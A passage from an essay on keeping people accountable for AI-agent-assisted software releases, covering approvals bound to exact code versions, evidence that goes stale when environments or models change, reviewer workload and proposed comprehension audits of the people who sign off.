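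In one case, a person approved an exact version for testing at 13:52, and by 14:16 the system had confirmed that it was running properly. At 14:59 a review led to a new version of the code, and the system cancelled the old approval and evidence. Less than an hour later, an agent checking a replacement found that its CI results were for an earlier state of the project, and stopped instead of reusing them. People kept control of the production release throughout.

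This is one episode at one company, reported by people who work there. Five changes reached the stage where one exact version is approved, and two of them stopped before merging, so approval did not automatically lead to a merge. The study's evidence about ownership is also limited because MewDesign's agents write to the repository through a person's account, and the author's name on a comment therefore does not reliably show whether a human or an agent wrote it. An approval system should distinguish between the two.

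Koch (2026), in *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition*, proposes a more general scheme for software, device firmware and circuit boards. It ties approvals and evidence to one exact version and to the policy in force at the time, and limits what each kind of evidence can prove. For example, a unit test can't establish that a human had authority, and a review by an AI model can't establish that the reviewer was organisationally independent. The scheme checks the approval again immediately before deployment, in case something has changed since it was given. Koch does not claim to have shown that this works better in production.

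An approval can become outdated even if the code doesn't change. The bank might change how it interprets yen amounts, or a supplier might replace an AI model the program depends on. Koch therefore also treats evidence as invalid after changes in the environment, the tools or the model. Someone still has to notice these changes, and a new rule at the bank will not appear in the company's repository.

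Binding each approval to a specific version also increases the number of approvals needed. If half of the payment company's 40 daily changes need a second approval because someone edited them after the first, the reviewer has to make 60 decisions a day, with eight minutes for each. She would probably understand each version less well, even though the company would know exactly which one she had approved.

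### Asking the signatory to explain

None of these rules establishes that the person who signs understands the decision. The operator of the healthcare platform approved every change herself and still could not tell whether her backups worked. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly at companies that develop advanced AI.

In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work and question the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The contributors must explain the design, the results and how the work could fail, without help from AI. The auditors give little notice so that people can't learn the material just for the meeting. If the contributors fail, the company must pause every release that depends on the work until they have fixed the problem.

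Auditors would examine only a sample of contributions. If the responsible people don't understand 25% of the contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If the share is 5%, auditors need 90 audits for the same chance. As with clean test runs, these figures assume random selection and independent failures.

The proposal addresses capacity more directly than a signature does. A team passes if, for each important question, at least one member can answer adequately. This is realistic for large projects, but a team could pass even if each member understands only their own part, which is how the payment company released its yen refunds. To prevent this, the auditors would have to ask the person who approved the release a question about the whole release.

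There may be nobody who can fully explain why an AI model behaves as it does, and Bodkin and colleagues do not expect contributors to explain more than the industry in general understands. On a strict reading of Romanchuk and Bondar's definition, almost every release of an advanced model would then be a responsibility vacuum. A more workable standard would require the decision-maker to know which aspects of the model nobody understands and to have limited its use accordingly.

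Ordinary software allows a stricter standard. An auditor could ask the payment company's head of operations what the bank does when it receives the number 500000. If she can say only that the test passes, the company should not deploy version 4.2 until someone has asked the bank.
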